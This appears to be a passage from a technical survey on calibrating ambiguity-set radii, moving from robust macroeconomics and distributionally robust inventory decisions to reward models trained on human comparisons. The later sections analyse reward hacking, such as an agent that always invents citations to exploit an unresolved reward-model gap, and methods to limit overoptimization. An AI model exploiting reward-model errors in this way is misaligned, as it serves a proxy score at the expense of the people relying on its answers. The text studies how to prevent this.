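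In earlier work, Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors had noticed that p was closely tied to the reward for bearing model uncertainty, whatever the details of the economy, but they had only an informal explanation. Anderson and colleagues explained it with an upper limit on the test's average error. Let R be the likelihood ratio of the worst-case model to the original one over a record of length N. The average error of the test is half the expected value of min(R, 1), taken under the original model. Since min(R, 1) can't exceed √R, the average error can't exceed half the expected value of √R. For a constant shift w, this gives

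p ≤ ½·exp(−N·w²/8)

The same shift w determines both the limit and the extra return that worried investors demand, so the two move together. Anderson and colleagues proved versions of the limit for shifts that vary with the state of the economy and for models with sudden jumps, where the simple formula for p doesn't apply.

The upper bound on p is loose: at a shift of 0.167, it is 22%, while the true p is 10%. A researcher who set the bound to 10% would allow a shift of 0.234, for which the true p is only 3.6%. Anyone comparing values of p across papers therefore has to check whether each is an error rate or an upper bound on one.

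### Fixing the radius in advance

In the procedure above, the researcher must solve the decision problem before computing p, because the worst-case model depends on what the decision maker stands to lose. Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object that this means choosing a new θ after the fact for every problem. They also object that Hansen and Sargent start from a cap on KL divergence but then hold its multiplier θ fixed, which turns a bounded set of models into a penalty on all models.

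Their alternative is to fix the set first, using the two error rates that statisticians already choose when they design a test. One is the chance of rejecting the baseline model when it is true, usually 5%. The other is the chance of missing the alternative when that is true, usually 20%. A model belongs in the set if a test with the first error rate would miss it more often than the second rate allows. Writing a and b for the two rates (they use α and β), the set contains every model whose shift never exceeds

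[Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − Φ⁻¹(a)]/√T

The radius is 2.48/√T for the usual rates, and the largest KL divergence in the set is 3.08 nats. The best test between the baseline and a model at the edge of the set would have an average error of about 10.7%, so the standard hypothesis-testing conventions give almost the same radius as p = 0.10.

The shift may vary over time and depend on past events, so the set includes alternatives that are not normal distributions. Balter and Pelsser prove that no model under the cap is easier to detect than one whose shift stays at the cap throughout. The likelihood ratio always averages 1 under the baseline, and the test's power rises with the ratio's spread around that average. Keeping the shift at the cap spreads the ratio the most.

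A cap on the total KL divergence does not guarantee a minimum detection error. *Methods for Robust Control* (Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström, 2006) describes p as a lower bound on the test's error, on the grounds that every other model within the cap is at least as hard to detect as the worst case. This is true if all the models are constant shifts, but not in general. Take an alternative model under which only 3.8% of the baseline's possible histories can occur, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Its KL divergence from the baseline is ln(1/0.038), or 3.3 nats, the same as for the constant shift at p = 0.10, but a test confuses the two models only 1.9% of the time on average. A 3.8% quantilizer has the same relation to π₀. A designer who wants every model in the set to be hard to detect therefore has to limit the shift at each step or test the alternatives directly.

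### Which p to use

No theory determines which value of p marks the limit of reasonable doubt, and researchers use p in different ways. Barillas and colleagues mainly used it as a check, looking for the amount of doubt that explains stock returns and then asking whether the resulting p was plausible. Okubo reports that they matched the returns with p between 0.01 and 0.05. Dennis and colleagues, who studied a central bank that doubts its model, chose p first and solved for θ.

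| Source | Record | Value of p | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barillas and colleagues | 235 past quarters | 0.01 to 0.05 | Matches stock returns |
| QuantEcon | 235 past quarters | 0.10 | Described as conservative |
| Dennis and colleagues | 200 simulated quarters | 0.20 | Chosen without further argument |
| Balter and Pelsser | A future period of length T | About 0.107 | The usual 5% and 20% error rates |

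Lowering the detection-error probability p from 0.20 to 0.05 doubles the shift and raises the KL radius from 1.4 to 5.4 nats. The strongest claim made for the method, that doubt explains the whole reward for holding stocks, is true only at p of about 0.03, where a test would identify the right model 97 times in 100. A skeptic could say that the household is then worrying about a model that the data could rule out.

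The usual defence is that p is at least a convention people can interpret. Few people know whether a θ of 6 is high or what a risk aversion of 168 would mean in daily life, but most can judge a one-in-ten chance of confusing two models. Because p means the same thing in different models, two researchers who choose different values can see how much of their disagreement about policy comes from that choice. This argument supports reporting p but not any particular value of it.

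### How long a record

The formula contains √T, so p also depends on how much data we assume the decision maker has. If we hold θ at 5.98 in the random-walk model, p is 20% with 100 quarters of data, 10% with 235 and 0.4% with 1,000. If we instead hold p at 10%, a household with 1,000 quarters should fear a shift of only 0.08, with an equivalent risk aversion of 17. On this view, the household should gradually lose its doubts as it learns, yet the models keep θ constant.

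Anderson and colleagues reply that learning takes too long to matter to someone who discounts the future. In the consumption example, the household would need another 539 quarters, about 135 years, to bring p from 10% down to 1% for the same pair of models. With a discount factor of 0.995, everything after that date has only 7% of the weight in its decisions, so it is reasonable for the household to treat its doubts as permanent. The reply is weaker where data arrive quickly compared with the decision maker's horizon.

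For Balter and Pelsser, T is how long the decision maker expects the structure of the economy to stay the same. They prefer this to basing T on past data because those data were already used to choose the baseline, and using them again to measure doubt about it would count them twice. It also lets the radius reflect the chance that the economy will change in ways that no past data reveal. But choosing T then requires judging when the next structural break will come, which may be no easier than choosing p.

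### Hard to detect is not the same as likely

A detection-error probability of 10% is the error rate that a researcher would expect before seeing the data, averaged over the two models with equal weight. It is not the probability that the worst-case model is true, and the observed data can give much stronger evidence against that model. In the random-walk example, the researchers estimated average growth from the same 235 quarters that they use in the test, so the household's model fits the observed average exactly, while the worst-case average is 2.56 standard errors below it. The data are about 27 times as likely under the household's model as under the worst case, and an ordinary one-sided test would reject the worst case at the 1% level.

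One reply is that the method doesn't need the alternative to be likely. Dennis and colleagues say robust control is for decision makers who are "unable or unwilling" to assign probabilities to the ways their model could be wrong. Anderson and colleagues even allow that the household's model may be exactly right and the misspecification "just in his head". On this view, the worst-case model is only a tool for finding a cautious plan.

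But that caution makes results worse if the model was right all along, and sometimes much worse. With p at 0.20, caution raised the loss of Dennis and colleagues' central bank by 49% when its model was correct, measured by the bank's own objective of stable inflation, output and interest rates. A decision maker with some idea of how likely the alternatives are would want to weigh that against the added loss, but p doesn't take those likelihoods into account.

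In this setting, a household that doubts its model makes the same choices as one that firmly believes the worst-case model. QuantEcon calls the second household a pessimistic Bayesian. We can't tell from data on consumption and asset prices whether people use the baseline model but doubt it or expect slower growth, so the model's success in matching stock returns is not evidence that people use a detection test to decide how much to doubt their model.

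### Equal p, unequal harm

Two mistakes with the same detection-error probability, p, can do different amounts of harm. At p = 0.10, the worst case leaves consumption 18% lower after 60 years in the random-walk model, but 4% lower in the trend-stationary model, where the effect of each shock fades. Barillas and colleagues report that the costs of model uncertainty are virtually identical in the two models at a fixed p. By QuantEcon's formulas, however, the household would give up 8% of its consumption to be rid of its doubts in the random-walk model and 1.7% in the trend-stationary one.

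The penalty and constraint forms lead to the same worst-case model but imply different welfare losses from uncertainty, because only the household in the penalty form counts the adversary's KL penalty as part of its own value. In log terms, the loss is twice as large under the constraint form. At p = 0.10 in the random-walk model, removing both doubt and ordinary fluctuations is worth about 16% of consumption under the constraint form, compared with 8% under the penalty form.

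Dennis and colleagues found a similar gap when they let the adversary distort different things. In one version, the central bank sees the current shocks before it acts, and the adversary can change only their average. In the other, the bank acts before seeing them, and the adversary can also change how much they vary. With p at 0.20 in both, θ is 33.3 in the first version and 20.9 in the second. The bank's loss when its model is right rises by 49% in the first and 2.1% in the second. At the same statistical distance, the adversary does far more damage by shifting averages, mainly through what households expect about future shocks.

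The gap is widest for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe is practically impossible under a model, but its true probability is one in 1,000 each quarter. The chance of seeing none in 235 quarters is 79%, so even the best test would pick the wrong model about 40% of the time. This alternative is much harder to distinguish from the baseline than the shift in average growth at p = 0.10, and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on p.

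## Choosing the radius from data in distributionally robust optimization

Macroeconomists choose p by convention, but a shop that orders stock every week can calculate a radius from its record of past demand, which is drawn from the true distribution. In what operations researchers call distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the decision maker picks the action with the lowest average cost under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set around the recorded one. In this section, δ is the radius of that set, not the discount factor as in the last section.

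Suppose a buyer orders crates of fruit before knowing the week's demand. Each crate costs $100, unsold fruit spoils, and each crate of unmet demand costs $300. With an order of z crates and a demand of y, the cost is

100·z + 300·(y − z)₊

Demand is always between 1 and 10 crates, and each level occurred ten times in a record of 100 weeks. A buyer who trusts the record orders 7 crates and pays $880 a week on average.

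Now let an adversary replace the recorded distribution with any other whose KL divergence from it is at most δ. If the buyer orders 9 crates, a shortage occurs only when demand is 10, which happened in 10% of the recorded weeks. The adversary can raise that share to the q that solves

q·ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.9) = δ

At δ = 0.085, q is 24% and the worst average cost is $973. With smaller orders, the buyer's shortage can vary in size, and the adversary's best response tilts the recorded probabilities exponentially toward high costs, as in the earlier sections.

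| Order | Average cost on the record | Worst average cost, δ = 0.019 | Worst average cost, δ = 0.085 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 crates | $880 | $943 | $1,016 |
| 8 crates | $890 | $930 | $978 |
| 9 crates | $930 | $949 | $973 |
| 10 crates | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best order is 7 crates for radii below about 0.004 nats, 8 up to about 0.07, 9 up to about 0.2, and 10 beyond that. The radii 0.019 and 0.085 come from the same 100 weeks and the same 95% confidence level, but they differ in what the buyer wants to be 95% sure of.

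### Covering the true distribution

The most cautious buyer wants the set to contain the true demand distribution with 95% probability. Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) used a classical large-sample result to size sets this way. If demand has m possible levels and the record has n independent observations, then 2n times the KL divergence between the record and the truth approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. It has m − 1 degrees of freedom because the m probabilities must add up to 1. With ten levels, there are nine degrees of freedom and the 95th percentile is 16.9. With 100 observations, dividing by 2n = 200 gives a radius of 0.085 nats.

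This radius depends on how finely the buyer divides demand. If the buyer counted in tenths of a crate and had 100 levels, the same formula would give 0.62 nats, and the buyer would order the maximum. The approximation would also be poor with one observation per level. If demand is continuous, the formula fails. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, point out that a KL set around a record can only reweight outcomes already in the record, so it never contains a continuous distribution.

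One remedy is to assume that the true distribution belongs to a family with d parameters, such as normal distributions, and fit the center of the set within that family. The chi-squared result then holds with d degrees of freedom. But Ma, Leung and colleagues (2019) warn in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* that the confidence level may be meaningless if the family is wrong. They consider the assumption too strong for financial data, which often have heavy tails.

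Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) used the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the weeks from a demand of 7 crates to a demand of 10 gives a distance of 0.3 crates. A Wasserstein set can include outcomes that never occurred in the record, so it can contain a continuous distribution. But the distance between the record and the true distribution shrinks very slowly with more data when the outcome has many dimensions. For d products it shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), so a buyer of ten products needs about 1,000 times as much data to halve the radius.

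As the Wasserstein radius grows, the order can stay the same and then jump. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that in this kind of problem the lowest worst-case cost equals the ordinary lowest cost plus the shortage cost times the radius, until that sum reaches the cost of ordering the maximum. The fruit buyer therefore orders 7 crates at any radius below 0.4 crates, the same as with no adversary, and 10 crates above it. Below 0.4 crates, a larger radius only raises the cost that the buyer can guarantee.

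Formulas for the Wasserstein radius usually contain constants that nobody knows. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace them with a simulation:

1. Choose a family of plausible distributions and pick many members of it.
2. From each member, draw many samples of the same size as the real record.
3. Compute the Wasserstein distance between each sample and the member it came from.
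4. For each member, find the distance that 95% of its samples stay within (or whatever confidence level applies).
5. Use the largest of these distances as the radius.

Papagoudis and Boskos applied this to placing two fire stations in a city ten units long and one unit wide, and got a radius of 0.319 from 100 past incidents at a confidence level of 70%. With a single radius, an adversary can concentrate the whole allowed shift in one part of the city, which rarely resembles sampling error. They therefore also divided the city into three regions and gave each its own radius, 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. Both calculations assume that each third of the city's built-up area has between 23% and 43% of the incidents. If the true share lies outside that range, the 70% confidence level no longer applies.

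### Covering only the cost

The buyer doesn't need the set to contain the true distribution. It is enough that the worst average cost in the set is at least as high as the true one. For small radii, according to theorems by Lam and by Duchi and Namkoong that Blanchet and colleagues review, the worst average cost in a KL set is approximately

average cost + √(2δ · variance of the cost)

The ordinary 95% confidence interval for an average cost extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n. The two expressions agree if 2δ = 1.96²/n, which gives δ = 3.84/200, or 0.019 nats. Since 3.84 is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, this is the earlier formula with one degree of freedom instead of nine. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong showed that the interval remains valid for large samples when the buyer chooses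 the order from the same data. For an order of 8 crates, the standard deviation of the weekly cost is $192, so the approximation gives $928, close to the exact $930.

The radius of 0.085 corresponds to 4.1 standard errors. If average costs follow a bell curve, the true cost of an order chosen in advance would exceed the worst case about once in 50,000 records, compared with once in 40 at 0.019. So the larger radius gives far more than the stated 95% to any one decision. The extra caution has a use if the buyer will make many decisions with the same set, for example on prices, staffing and storage, and wants the guarantee to hold for all of them at once. (By the formula of the last section, the detection-error probabilities are about 2% at 0.085 and 16% at 0.019.)

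A buyer who worries only about underestimating the cost can use an even smaller radius. A one-sided 95% limit lies 1.645 standard errors above the average, which gives a radius of 0.014.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy proposed a related rule that covers the best decision instead of its cost. They choose the smallest radius for which, with 95% probability, at least one distribution in the set would make the truly best decision optimal. The degrees of freedom are then the number of order quantities the buyer chooses. A single order has one, so the KL radius is again 0.019. With 50 separate orders there can be 50, which raises the radius to 0.34. The rule helps most with Wasserstein sets. In the squared distance units they use, this radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n regardless of the number of products, while a radius that covers the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d).

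### Testing candidate radii on held-out data

Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke (2020), in *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, argue that radii from theory are typically too cautious, even when the unknown constants can be estimated. They use cross-validation:

1. Split the record at random into K parts of about equal size.
2. Leave out one part. For each candidate radius, find the robust order from the remaining parts.
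3. Compute what that order would have cost in the weeks that were left out.
4. Repeat for every part, and pick the radius with the lowest average cost.
5. Find the final order using the whole record and this radius.

In the fruit example, suppose that each of the ten parts contains every demand level once. When one part is held out, the other 90 weeks have the same proportions as the full record, so each radius leads to the same order as before, and the held-out cost is the average cost in the table. The lowest average cost is $880, for 7 crates, so cross-validation picks a radius below 0.004, and the buyer orders the same amount as someone who trusts the record completely.

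The choice is also noisy. Ordering 8 crates instead of 7 costs $10 a week more on the 100-week record, but the standard error of that difference is about $14. A slightly different record would have favored 8 crates and a radius up to about 17 times larger.

Kannan and colleagues face a further problem because their buyer forecasts demand from other information, such as past sales or web searches. Few earlier weeks had the same forecast as this week, so there is no held-out sample from the distribution of demand given this week's forecast. Their simplest method uses the forecasts to choose the order but not the radius. Another cross-validates the whole procedure, including the forecasting model.

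Gotoh, Kim and Lim argue that average cost alone is the wrong criterion for choosing the radius. They proved that a little robustness greatly reduces the variance of the results on new data while barely changing their average. To measure this trade-off, they use the bootstrap, sampling the real data with replacement to create many artificial datasets, and find the robust decision for each dataset and candidate radius. They then plot the mean of the results against their variance to get a frontier, and the decision maker picks a point on it.

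In the fruit example, going from 7 crates to 8 raises the average cost by 1% but lowers the standard deviation of the weekly cost from $306 to $192. Going from 8 to 9 raises the average by a further 4% and lowers the standard deviation to $90. Most buyers would probably accept the first step, which requires a radius of at least 0.004. Whether to take the second depends on how much the buyer minds a bad week, which the bootstrap doesn't measure.

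### Testing the guarantee itself

Zhou and colleagues choose the radius by checking how often the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the average cost in new data. Their decision maker orders a quantity z between 0 and 1 and pays z + 20·(y − z)₊, where y is demand, so a shortage costs 20 times as much as an order of the same size. The best order is the level that demand exceeds only 5% of the time. They set aside 500 new outcomes and divide them into 50 batches of ten. For each candidate radius, they find the robust order and its worst-case cost, which they call the certificate. A batch passes if the order's average cost on it is no higher than the certificate. They choose the smallest radius at which at least 90% of the batches pass.

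The batch size strongly affects this radius. In the fruit example, the average cost of ordering 8 crates over ten weeks has a standard error of about $61. Covering nine batches out of ten takes 1.28 standard errors, which corresponds to a KL radius of roughly 1.28²/20, or 0.08 nats. A longer record wouldn't lower the radius, because the certificate has to cover random variation over ten weeks as well as the buyer's uncertainty about demand. Zhou and colleagues note that passing this test is different from covering the true average cost or the true distribution.

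They used the rule to compare ways of handling a wrong forecasting model. The model was a normal distribution with a constant spread, fitted to 1,000 outcomes. In four simulated settings, the true distribution

- moved after the model was fitted,
- had a spread that changed with the circumstances,
- was skewed, or
- had a rare second peak, in which 8% of outcomes were far above the rest.

Two of the baselines were a Wasserstein set around the original forecast and one around a forecast refitted on new data. Their method, diagnostic transport, corrects the forecast without refitting the model. For each new outcome, they compute the probability that the forecast gave to results that low or lower. If the forecast is right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are close to 1, the forecast's upper tail is too thin. They fit a curve to the pattern of these probabilities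 and use it to adjust the forecast and every distribution in the ambiguity set. Two other baselines used the corrected forecast, one with no ambiguity set and one with an ordinary Wasserstein set.

They measured regret, the extra average cost compared with the best possible order, over 100 repetitions with between 100 and 6,400 new outcomes. When the distribution had only moved, refitting caught up with diagnostic transport once there were enough data. In the other three settings it didn't, since no normal distribution with a constant spread has the right shape. Moving the whole set helped most with the rare second peak, where diagnostic transport did much better than an ordinary Wasserstein set around the same corrected forecast. A small example in the paper's appendix shows why. Demand is forecast at 0.8 and the radius is 0.015. The buyer orders the maximum of 1 with the ordinary set but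 0.9 with the moved set, which lowers the guaranteed cost from 1 to 0.96.

Zhou and colleagues also used records of power outages in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2024. Each month, the decision maker prepared for outages of a certain length, and the method adjusted each radius to keep the share of certificates that held over the previous 12 months near 90%. Decisions based on the original forecast became increasingly conservative. Refitting reduced this conservatism but was sensitive to changes over time, and the methods with the corrected forecast had lower and steadier regret over most of the period. Diagnostic transport generally did at least as well as using the corrected forecast without an ambiguity set. This modest advantage suggests that most of the improvement came from correcting the forecast and comparatively little from the radius.

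### Starting from a target

All these rules give the buyer a radius that is hard to judge. Ma and colleagues observe that a KL radius of 0.01 has no obvious relation to sales or returns, and they translate it into a limit on losses. For an investor, a radius of 0.01 might be equivalent to requiring at most a 2% chance of a return below −13%.

The buyer can also reverse the calculation by naming an acceptable cost and choosing the order that stays within it over the largest radius. If the target is $950 a week, 8 crates meet it for every distribution within 0.042 nats of the record, compared with 0.024 for 7 crates and 0.021 for 9. If the target is $980, 9 crates are best, with a radius of 0.11. An order of 10 crates always meets a target of $1,000. No order meets a target below $880, even if the record is exactly right.

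Long, Sim and Zhou developed a version of this idea, robust satisficing, that lets the average cost exceed the target, but only in proportion to how wrong the record is. For each order, they find the smallest k such that, under every distribution, the average cost exceeds the target by at most k times that distribution's distance from the record. They then choose the order with the lowest k. With KL divergence as the distance, k is the adversary's penalty per nat, ξ in the first section, so this is the penalty form with ξ derived from a target.

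The two versions can give different answers. At a target of $950, k is about $407 per nat for 8 crates and $271 for 9, so robust satisficing favors 9 crates, even though the target holds over a larger radius with 8. With 9 crates the buyer is never short by more than one crate, which limits the cost under distributions far from the record. With 8, the cost can rise further once the distribution is outside that radius.

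Setting a target requires no confidence level and no assumption about how the record was produced. But the buyer still has to choose the target, and changing it by $30 changes the best order.

### When the objective is wrong

Blanchet and colleagues distinguish two reasons for using an ambiguity set. If the decision maker fears only that the sample is too small, the radius should shrink to zero as data accumulate, because the sample's distribution converges to the true one. If the decision maker fears that conditions will change after the decision, the right radius also depends on their attitude to risk, and choosing it is "not purely a statistical problem". A wrong objective is a third reason to use an ambiguity set, and in that case more data from the same source can make the problem worse.

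Suppose the $300 in the buyer's formula is a proxy, and the true cost of a missing crate is $900 because some disappointed customers never return. The best order is then 9 crates, at a true average cost of $990. Suppose also that the buyer keeps using $300 and the radius that covers the true demand distribution, and that the demand levels stay equally common as the record grows.

| Weeks of data | Radius | Order | Average cost by the proxy | True average cost |
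|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.085 | 9 crates | $930 | $990 |
| 1,000 | 0.0085 | 8 crates | $890 | $1,070 |
| 10,000 | 0.00085 | 7 crates | $880 | $1,240 |

With 100 weeks of data, the buyer happens to order the right amount because caution about demand offsets the error in the shortage cost. As more data comes in, the caution disappears but the error remains, so the proxy cost improves at every step while the true cost gets worse.

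Forecasting models have a similar problem when their form is wrong. Kannan and colleagues show that the fitted model converges to the best approximation in its family, and the decisions converge to the best ones for that approximation. Zhou and colleagues add that a Wasserstein set around such a model can contain the true distribution only if its radius is at least the model's distance from that distribution, which more data doesn't reduce. Diagnostic transport removes this distance by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The designers of an AI system can't make a similar correction if they record only proxy scores. Cross-validation can't reveal the bias either, because the proxy also scores the held-out data. A certificate that holds for 90% of batches therefore applies only to proxy scores.

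The rules do apply to the uncertainty that remains after people have judged a sample of actions. If an audit of 1,000 ordinary actions puts the average error k at 0.05 ± 0.01, an audit of 100,000 would put it at 0.05 ± 0.001. The margin shrinks as the buyer's radius does, but the error stays at 0.05, and the quantile or the penalty has to allow for all of it.

Robust satisficing applies here in part. Designers could choose a proxy score that is good enough and pick the policy with the smallest KL divergence from π₀ that reaches it. The best policy is again the exponentially tilted one, and the target determines β. In the bell-curve example, a target one standard deviation above average gives β = 1 and a divergence of 0.5 nats. This limits how far the agent optimizes, but the target is in units of the proxy, so the designers still need an estimate of the proxy's error to know how much reaching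 it would improve the true objective.

The rules also assume that the decision doesn't affect the distribution. Customers want the same amount of fruit however much the buyer orders. An agent's policy, by contrast, determines which actions occur and therefore which errors matter. The 10% quantilizer's distribution of actions is 2.3 nats from π₀, about 27 times the radius that covers the true distribution with 100 observations. So even a long record of ordinary actions leaves the quantilizer's average error uncertain.

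The buyer would face the same difficulty if the shop recorded sales instead of demand. Suppose the shop has always ordered 5 crates. In half the weeks customers wanted more, but the shop sold and recorded 5. No recorded week is above 5, and a KL set can only reweight recorded levels, so the buyer never orders more than 5 crates at any radius. The shop pays $950 a week on average instead of the $880 it would pay with 7 crates. Recording 100,000 such weeks would only shrink the radius around the wrong distribution. To find out how much customers want, the buyer has to order more than 5 crates and see what sells.

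## A radius around a reward model learned from human comparisons

Designers who fine-tune a language model usually have evidence about the true objective in the human comparisons used to train the reward model. In each comparison, a person chose between two answers to the same prompt. Designers can set the radius to the largest distance between the true and learned rewards that is still consistent with these comparisons.

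### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry rule gives each answer a reward r and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The log-odds of preferring A, log(P/(1 − P)), then equal r_A − r_B. People pick A 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

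Human comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, since adding five points to every answer to a prompt leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A one-point difference in reward is one unit of log-odds, so an error in the difference between two answers' rewards gives a wrong prediction of how often people choose one over the other.

A single unlucky comparison can make the learned rewards badly wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first answer with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The third answer wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the rewards that best fit the data put it infinitely far above the first, and an agent that maximizes the learned reward always gives an answer whose true reward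 is 0. A KL penalty doesn't help, because exp(r/β) is infinite for the third answer at every β.

In practice, learned rewards never reach infinity, partly because designers often stop training after one pass through the data, when the model's predictions on new comparisons start to get worse. Zhu and colleagues propose updating the data along with the model, moving the recorded choices toward the model's predicted probabilities in each pass. The rewards then stay accurate for answers with many comparisons, and the method largely ignores answers with few.

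### What the comparisons can't rule out

The detection-error probability from robust macroeconomics also works for comparisons. Suppose that two reward models differ by d in their log-odds for some type of pair, and that the record has n comparisons of that type. If both models consider the pair nearly even, each choice moves the log likelihood ratio by about d/2 toward one model or the other. Over n comparisons, the log ratio has a mean of nd²/8 in favor of the right model and a standard deviation of d√n/2. The test errs when the log ratio has the wrong sign, which puts it d√n/4 standard deviations from its mean, so

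p ≈ Φ(−d√n/4)

At an error rate of 10%, the largest gap that escapes the test is d = 5.13/√n.

| Comparisons of this type | Unresolved gap in log-odds | If the model predicts 50%, the truth could be |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 63% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 1 or 2 | no limit | 100% |

The approximation assumes near-even pairs and small gaps, but it is still accurate at ten comparisons, where the exact error for two models with log-odds of +0.81 and −0.81 is 10.9%. The approximation fails at one or two comparisons, which is why the last row doesn't follow the formula. If people are evenly split on a pair, a given answer wins twice in a row a quarter of the time, so two comparisons can't reliably distinguish that pair from one on which everyone prefers that answer. The formula also underestimates the unresolved gap for lopsided pairs, because people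 choose the favorite almost every time under either model. When people prefer one answer 95% of the time, 1,000 comparisons leave a gap of 0.37 unresolved, instead of the 0.16 the formula gives.

So the total size of the dataset is a poor guide to the errors that matter. Suppose that designers have 10,000 comparisons, and that one in a thousand involves an answer with an invented citation. Those ten comparisons leave a gap of 1.6 unresolved. An error that large adds only 0.0016 to the proxy's average error under π₀, but an agent that always invents citations would receive the full 1.6 points. Reducing the gap to 0.16 takes 1,000 comparisons involving such answers, which designers can either collect on purpose or obtain by sampling a million comparisons at random.

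Because each comparison contributes d²/8 nats, the formula also limits the errors of all types taken together. With N comparisons in total, the test misses any alternative whose root-mean-square gap is below 5.13/√N, or 0.05 for 10,000. If each comparison is between an answer from π₀ and one whose reward is well known, this gap is the root-mean-square error that the chi-squared bound needs, and the agent's average error is at most that error times √(1 + χ²). This limit is 0.16 for the 10% quantilizer and 0.51 for the KL-penalized policy with the same divergence of 2.3 nats. A KL penalty's ambiguity set fits comparison data poorly because it allows an overestimate of only β·ln(1/p) on answers with base probability p, whereas the gap that comparisons can't resolve grows like 1/√p and has no limit once the expected number of comparisons falls to one or two.

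However, the test considers one alternative at a time, and the truth is probably further away than the radius of 0.05. Suppose the 10,000 comparisons split evenly among 1,000 types of answer and the reward model can give each type its own reward. With ten comparisons per type, each fitted gap has a standard error of about 2/√10, or 0.63, so the typical error is 12 times the radius. The fruit buyer likewise needed a much larger radius to cover the whole distribution of demand than to cover one cost. A neural network does better than separate estimates because it generalizes between similar answers, but nobody knows by how much.

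### Optimizing against the worst reward that fits

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe earlier proposals by Zhu and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues. These methods draw a confidence region around the rewards that best fit the human comparisons, then choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic rewards in that region. According to Liu, Lu and colleagues, such methods either assume that rewards are linear or involve steps that nobody can carry out for a language model.

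Their alternative replaces the region with a price. The adversary may choose any reward function r but pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

max over π of [ min over r of { η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)) + L(r) } ]

L(r) measures how poorly r fits the comparisons, as the average negative log-likelihood per comparison, and η sets how strongly the adversary works against the agent. The formula subtracts the average reward of some baseline answers, such as the preferred answers in the dataset, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

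We can translate η into a limit on probability ratios. Suppose a type of answer makes up a share p of the comparisons, people like it about as much as the alternatives, and the agent gives it with probability π. Lowering its reward by one point gains the adversary η·π and raises the average misfit by at most p/2. If π/p is above 1/(2η), the adversary therefore gains by cutting the reward as far as the reward model permits. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005, which gives a threshold of 100. A 1% quantilizer has the same limit, but on the ratio to the base distribution instead of the comparisons.

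The method comes with a guarantee. With 95% probability, the agent's true average reward falls short of any competing policy π* by at most

[ 0.61·(1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·√ln(M/0.05) + KL(π*‖π₀) ] / √N

This shrinks as the number of comparisons N grows, and it requires only that the comparisons cover the competing policy well, not every possible answer. But it contains three constants designers don't know. R is the largest reward any candidate reward function can give, with 0 as the smallest. C measures how well the comparisons cover the competing policy, much as √(1 + χ²) does. M is the covering number, which counts how many meaningfully different reward functions the model could represent.

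With realistic values, the guarantee is vacuous. For 60,000 comparisons, R = 5, and the very favorable values C = 1 and M = 1, the formula bounds the shortfall at 193 points, although the largest possible shortfall is 5. Lowering the bound to 5 would take about 90 million comparisons. The bound is this large mostly because of the factor (1 + e^R)². With R = 2 and the other values unchanged, it falls to 0.6.

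The theory also sets both coefficients, with β = 1/√N and η depending on R and M. For R = 5 and 60,000 comparisons, η would be about 0.0000016 if M is 1 and about 0.0009 if the logarithm of M is a million. Liu and colleagues instead chose η = 0.005 by comparing results on a held-out part of the training data. Their table of training settings lists 0.01 and 0.05 under "eta", presumably a misprint for β, with a note that these values come from a public training recipe. The theory's β would be about 0.004 for the larger of their two datasets and 0.012 for the smaller.

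The KL penalty gives the agent's best reply a closed form, and substituting it reduces the game to the DPO loss plus a term, weighted by ηβ, that rewards imitating the preferred answers. In a small example, the three possible answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the best answer to the middle one. DPO pushes the middle answer's probability to zero but doesn't determine how the other two answers share it, so the model could give the zero-reward answer half the time. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to the best answer.

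The gains were small with two language models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged 150 pairs of answers for each model and preferred the new method to DPO 56% and 54% of the time. Each rate has a standard error of about four points, so neither alone is clearly different from 50%. The new method also scored slightly higher on two public benchmarks with both models.

### A budget of error for each prompt

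Wang and colleagues put their radius δ on the rewards directly. For each prompt, the learned reward model gives a list of rewards, one for every possible answer. People disagree, so the true rewards are a distribution over such lists, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned list. The agent's average reward depends only on the average reward of each answer, so this set can be replaced by a simpler set of average rewards. In the version that Wang and colleagues implemented, the absolute errors in these averages, summed over all answers, may total at most δ.

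Suppose the agent maximizes its worst-case value. The adversary then subtracts all of δ from the reward of the answer the agent gives most often, so the agent does best by giving equal probability to the top m answers. This is a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over all answers, with k equal to δ divided by the number of answers.

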